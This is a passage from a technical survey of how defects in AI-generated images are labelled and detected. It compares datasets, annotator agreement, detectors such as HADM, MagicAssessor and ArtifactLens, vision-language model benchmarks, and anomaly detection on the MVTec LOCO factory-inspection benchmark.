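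To label more images, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did not mark where the defects were in *MagicMirror*. Their annotators first judged whether an image was normal, then chose from categories such as abnormal human anatomy or irrational interaction between objects, with subtypes such as a deformed hand. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both outlines of the defects and seven categories, ranging from warped edges to violations of common sense and physics.

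| Dataset | Generated images | What people marked | Types of defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL4VST | 10,168 | Pixels | One |
| RichHF-18K | 11,140 | Points, plus a plausibility score | One |
| Human Artifact Dataset (Wang, Zhang and Zhang) | 37,554 | Boxes | 18 |
| MagicData340K (Wang, Hu and colleagues) | 343,269 | Labels for the whole image | Six, with subtypes |
| X-AIGD (Xiao and colleagues) | about 3,000 | Pixels | Seven |

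### How far people agree

People often disagree about what counts as a defect. *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Inpainting* (2022), an early dataset of images with filled-in regions, describes the task as highly subjective. Five experts labeled its images, and one person then checked all the labels. This check makes the labels more consistent but also ties them to one person's standard.

Xiao and colleagues kept the disagreements instead. Three people marked defects in each image in turn, and each could add any that the previous ones had missed. Three other people then rated how clear the marked defects were in a sample of the images.

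*ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people agree on hand defects by having ten people each review 600 images from three existing datasets. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.64 across pairs of reviewers. If two people each call half the images defective, a kappa of 0.64 means they agree on 82% of them. The reviewers' majority vote found only 61.8% of the hand defects labelled in the datasets. Small or blurred hands, artistic styles and partly hidden fingers caused many of the disagreements.

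An apparent detector error can be a mistake in the human labels. Wang, Zhang and Zhang checked their own detector's confident "false alarms" and found several real defects that the annotators had missed, including extra arms in a less prominent part of a picture.

### How common defects are

Defect rates depend heavily on what annotators count as a defect. In MagicData340K, which covers three 2024 generators among others, annotators found a defect in 37.0% of images from FLUX.1-dev, 42.1% from Midjourney and 60.4% from Stable Diffusion 3. Of the defective images, 61.5% had abnormal human anatomy. Xiao and colleagues' annotators marked 976 defects in at most 200 FLUX.1-dev images, or about five per image. The two projects used different prompts, but a stricter standard probably explains much of the gap, since more than half of the 976 defects were distorted edges or shapes.

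Wang, Hu and colleagues used their trained detector instead of people to check images from 2025 generators. It flagged about 37% of images from OpenAI's GPT-image-1. For prompts about people, 55% of GPT-image-1's images either had abnormal anatomy or didn't show the requested person. These figures are only estimates, because the detector misses about a third of defects and also flags some images without defects.

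Newer generators still produce clear defects. In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched around 13,000 images, mostly from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 [klein], and kept 356 that each had one prominent defect. They discarded complicated scenes and defects that were hard to describe, so the 2.7% they kept is probably far below the true defect rate.

### A detector for human bodies

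Wang, Zhang and Zhang trained two networks, together called HADM, on 33,374 images from SDXL, DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. One finds local defects and the other global ones. Both use a standard object-detection design, in which a vision transformer computes a map of features and a second stage proposes and refines boxes. Because the features keep their positions, the design avoids the loss that pooling causes. The training data also included many photographs of real people with no boxes, to train the networks not to flag unusual poses as defects.

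The usual measure for boxes is AP50. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with an annotated box is at least half of the area the two cover together. AP50 then averages the share of correct boxes over all levels of strictness, and 100 is perfect. The local network's results were:

| Generator | AP50 for badly drawn hands | Average AP50 for all body parts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 88.9 | 70.7 |
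| SDXL | 80.1 | 39.5 |
| Midjourney | 54.4 | 22.3 |
| DALL-E 3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |

Defects were harder to find in images from the better generators. Wang, Zhang and Zhang suggest that these images contain subtler defects and a larger share of ambiguous cases. Some of the averages also rest on very few examples. For DALL-E 2, there was only one badly drawn torso.

The global network is more relevant to semantic corruption because its task includes detecting the wrong number of parts. Its average AP50 was 23.9, with 42.9 for extra hands, 32.0 for extra arms, and 0 for both missing hands and missing arms. The test images contained only two missing hands and five missing arms, so the zeros are weak evidence of how well the network detects missing hands and arms. The training set had 8,766 global defects and 67,685 local ones, which may explain part of the difference between the two networks.

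Wang, Zhang and Zhang counted HADM's predictions on images from generators outside its training data. HADM predicted 9.98 boxes per image for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model, but only 0.45 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.11 for portraits of real people. The order is plausible, but without labels we can't tell whether FLUX.1-dev's images had fewer errors or HADM missed more of them. In one real portrait, HADM mislabelled the claws of the film character Wolverine as an extra hand.

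HADM's predictions were at least useful as feedback. After Wang, Zhang and Zhang used them to retrain SDXL, 15 people compared images from the old and new versions. They preferred the new version's human figures in 55% of comparisons and the old version's in 39%.

### A detector that explains its answer

Wang, Hu and colleagues' detector, MagicAssessor, is a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes an image and a text and answers in text. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and trained it in two stages:

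1. The model learned to imitate written explanations. People described each defect in a sample of images, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into step-by-step reasoning.
2. The model wrote several answers for each image, and training reinforced those that earned more than the group's average. A correct format earned 8 points, the right decision between normal and defective 4, the right categories up to 2 and the right subtypes up to 1. If the reasoning contradicted the final answer, the total was zero.

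Image generators draw hands badly so often that a detector can score well by calling every hand defective, so the researchers added training images with correct hands. They also balanced each batch, making half the images normal and dividing the other half equally among the four main types of defect.

On held-out images, 77.6% of those that MagicAssessor flagged were defective (its precision), and it flagged 63.8% of the defective ones (its recall). The results by type of defect, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison, were:

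| Type of defect | MagicAssessor, precision | MagicAssessor, recall | Gemini 2.5 Pro, precision | Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human anatomy | 89.6% | 61.8% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Animal anatomy | 58.1% | 65.6% | 54.8% | 32.4% |
| Interaction between objects | 36.7% | 46.2% | 25.7% | 22.1% |
| Shape of objects | 33.6% | 36.2% | 16.1% | 41.3% |

Training on labels helped most with anatomy defects, the most frequent type. Nearly two thirds of MagicAssessor's warnings about interaction defects were wrong. This category covers many spatial errors, such as objects that merge or overlap incorrectly. Objects come in so many shapes that even a large dataset contains few examples of any one kind.

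### Other datasets and other generators

Burgess and colleagues tested several detectors on five datasets of defects in generated people, each with its own generators and labeling rules. They also built ArtifactLens, a system that improves an existing VLM without changing its weights. It crops the image around each person or body part and uses separate "specialists" to check for different defects, such as deformed hands or missing legs. Each specialist's prompt includes ten labeled images similar to the one being tested. These come in pairs of similar images, only one of which has the defect. The system flags the image if any specialist finds a defect.

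They compared the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is high only if both are high, but it can still be misleading when most test images are defective. If a share p is defective, flagging every image gives a precision of p, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). Burgess and colleagues list defect rates of 65% to 71% for the five datasets. The first row below is calculated from those rates, and the others are averages from the paper:

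| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every image | 67.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| HADM | 77.3% | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| MagicAssessor | 80.8% | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o, plain question | 80.7% | 13.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o in ArtifactLens | 76.6% | 86.5% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in ArtifactLens | 75.5% | 90.6% | 81.7% |

By this measure, the best system scores one point higher than a detector that ignores the image. Its precision is clearly above 67.6%, so it has learned something, but a rough calculation from the averages suggests that it flags about 61% of defect-free images, compared with about 36% for MagicAssessor. The "any specialist" rule probably contributes to these false alarms. If seven specialists each wrongly flagged 5% of defect-free images, independently of one another, the system would flag about 30% of them.

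The same problem appears in the tests of MagicAssessor. A version trained without balanced batches flagged 96.5% of defective images, but its precision was 53.4%, so it flagged most defect-free images too. Its F1 was 68.7%, barely below the final model's 70.0%.

The test does use labeled images to check how well detectors transfer between datasets. HADM's F1 was 86.5% on its own dataset but 61.1% on AIGC-HA, whose images come from a collection of generated videos. AHD, a detector trained for images like those in AIGC-HA, had an F1 of 79.1% on AIGC-HA and 53.7% on HADM's dataset.

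Detectors that mark pixels seem to transfer less well. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on images with one prominent defect, giving each detector four boxes to choose from. They counted the box with the highest average score as the detector's choice. LEGION, the best of the three, chose the right box for fewer than half the images. The model trained on PAL4VST had an accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing.

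### Questions about an image

A VLM can also check an image without special training, by answering questions about it:

1. Turn the prompt, or a description of the scene, into questions with definite answers.
2. Have the model answer each question from the image.
3. Score the image by the share of answers that match the expected ones.

For the prompt "a man holding a banana", asking whether there is a man and whether he is holding a banana checks that the generator followed the prompt. An image can pass both questions even if the man has six fingers. To find that defect, the questions must cover details that people assume but don't write in the prompt, such as the number of fingers on a hand.

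Zhang and colleagues' benchmark contains such a case. In one generated picture, a man with an extra finger on his left hand holds a banana. The benchmark asks four questions, each in a separate conversation:

1. Does the image contain a prominent defect? (Yes.)
2. Which part of the image contains it: his eyes, his right hand, the banana, his left hand or none of these? (His left hand.)
3. Which of four boxes contains it, if any? (The one around his left hand.)
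4. Which description fits: misshapen pupils, an unnatural right hand, an unnaturally smooth banana, extra fingers on his left hand or none of these? (Extra fingers.)

When Zhang and colleagues asked several VLMs for an open-ended description of the defect, most pointed to the wrong place, such as the banana's stem, and none described the defect correctly. A yes-or-no test would have counted these answers as successes.

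The full benchmark has 475 defective images, 356 real photographs and 119 generated images without the defect in question. Guessing would get all four answers right for 0.4% of images. These are the results for five of the 20 models, which date from 2025 and early 2026:

| | Defective images flagged | All four answers right on defective images | Real photographs not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 53.3% | 50.3% |
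| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3% | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 32.6% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 11.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 1.9% | 100% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

People did so well because the benchmark includes only conspicuous defects. Several models differ mainly in how often they report a defect. In a batch of 1,000 images, 130 of them defective, Gemini 3.1 Pro would catch 129 but also flag about 430 of the others if it flagged them as often as it flags real photographs. The smaller Flash Lite would catch 108 and wrongly flag about 59, so it would be the more useful filter even though it locates and describes defects less reliably.

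The 119 generated images without the defect are a stricter test. Zhang and colleagues used an editing model to add a defect to each one, then also asked questions 2 to 4 about the original. None of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Flash Lite answered "none of these" to all three questions for any original, whereas people did so for 99.2% of them. Each question begins "If there is a clearly visible artifact", which may partly explain the models' results, although people were given the same wording.

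GPT-4o's recall also depends on how it is asked. In Burgess and colleagues' test, it rose from 13.5% with a plain question to 86.5% in ArtifactLens. In examples from *Is this Generated Person Existed in Real-world?* (2024), GPT-4o correctly listed the parts of a normal body but then answered that an abnormal body had no missing or extra parts. Showing GPT-4o four labeled examples didn't help in Wang, Zhang and Zhang's experiment. ArtifactLens used ten examples chosen for each image, which may explain the different outcome. Burgess and colleagues conclude that the model can already detect many defects but is biased against reporting them.

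### Normal parts in the wrong arrangement

MVTec LOCO, a factory-inspection benchmark of 3,644 photographs in five product categories, separates wrong details from wrong arrangements more cleanly. Detectors train only on its photographs of normal products. *UniSLAD* (2026) describes the benchmark's "structural" anomalies as local damage, such as scratches, dents and contamination, and its "logical" anomalies as violations of a rule about the whole product, such as a missing or misplaced object. A logical anomaly is therefore close to a semantic corruption, though in a photograph of a real object.

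PatchCore is a well-known detector for local damage. It stores the features of many small patches from normal images. It then compares each patch of a new image with its closest stored match and bases the image's score on the worst match. A scratch produces a patch unlike any of those stored. But suppose a tray should have one pin in every compartment, and one compartment is empty. The patches there show bare tray, which also appears around the pins in normal images, so each may have a close match.

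PatchCore's AUROC is about 99% on MVTec AD, an older benchmark with mostly local damage. On MVTec LOCO, it was only 68.7% in a test with four normal images per category, according to *TMUAD* (2025). LogSAD, a method designed for both kinds of anomaly, reached 86.3% in the same test. The small number of training images accounts for some of PatchCore's drop, but LogSAD had the same number.

A method can be poor at detecting both logical and structural anomalies. In *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026), f-AnoGAN, an older method that reconstructs images with a GAN, had an AUROC of 65.9% on logical anomalies and 62.7% on structural ones. The paper's own method, TFA-Net, had the highest AUROC in the comparison on structural anomalies, at 85.4%, but came second on logical ones to GCAD, a method tailored to MVTec LOCO.

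Newer methods do much better. *SALAD* (2025) adds a branch that models how the parts of a product fit together. Its average AUROC was 96.1%, three points above the best earlier method, and it scored highest on both logical and structural anomalies. It also averaged 98.3% on two benchmarks of local damage, so a detector can learn how parts are arranged and still be good at finding scratches.

*Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) combines patch memories with branches that check, among other things, how many objects of each type are present. With only the patch memories on, the method matched PatchCore's 99.1% on MVTec AD. With all five branches on, however, the average fell to 78.4%, presumably because the additional checks gave high anomaly scores to normal products with no fixed arrangement. The user therefore has to know in advance which kind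 of defect to expect, even though the method trains on no examples of defects.

Counting the parts can also miss defects. *TMUAD* reports that its method missed a tray with two pins in one compartment because the total numbers of pins and compartments were both correct. The method treated compartments as background, so it didn't check which compartment each pin was in.

These products are also far more regular than most generated images. A fixed camera photographs the same kind of tray each time, so a few normal examples show most of the rules a normal tray follows. Hands, by contrast, appear in many poses, and an unusual arrangement of fingers is usually a gesture rather than a defect.

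### Trained detectors and general scores on the same images

A detector trained on labels mainly finds the kinds of defects that were labeled. DiffDoctor, another system in Burgess and colleagues' comparison, was trained mostly on missing and extra body parts and found only 42.5% of defective images. Xiao and colleagues' segmentation network, trained on all seven of their categories, found 54.2% of the pixels in malformed symbols and 50.1% in distorted edges and shapes, but only 0.3% in violations of physics, which made up less than 2% of the labeled defects. Scores that need no labels could cover such rare cases, but few studies have tested them on the same generated images as a trained detector.

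Wang, Zhang and Zhang compared HADM with general scores of image quality. Two of these, HPS-v2 and ImageReward, were trained on people's preferences between whole images, without any labels for anatomical errors. Both had AUROCs below 50% at telling images with defects in human figures from those without, while HADM was well above chance for all four generators. HADM had an advantage because it was trained on images from the same generators. HumanRefiner, trained only on SDXL images, came close to HADM on SDXL but did much worse on DALL-E 3 and Midjourney.

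Xiao and colleagues compared their network, which was trained on the marked defects, with seven detectors trained to tell generated images from real ones. They computed heat maps of the regions that most influenced each detector's decision and measured their overlap with the marked defects, as the shared area divided by the combined area. The overlap was between 0.4% and 9.0% for the detectors, compared with 27.2% for their network, which suggests that the detectors largely ignored defects. Heat maps are an imperfect guide to what a detector uses, but the detectors were also not consistently better at recognising generated images with visible defects than those without.

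Neither comparison included ODIN or the Mahalanobis score.
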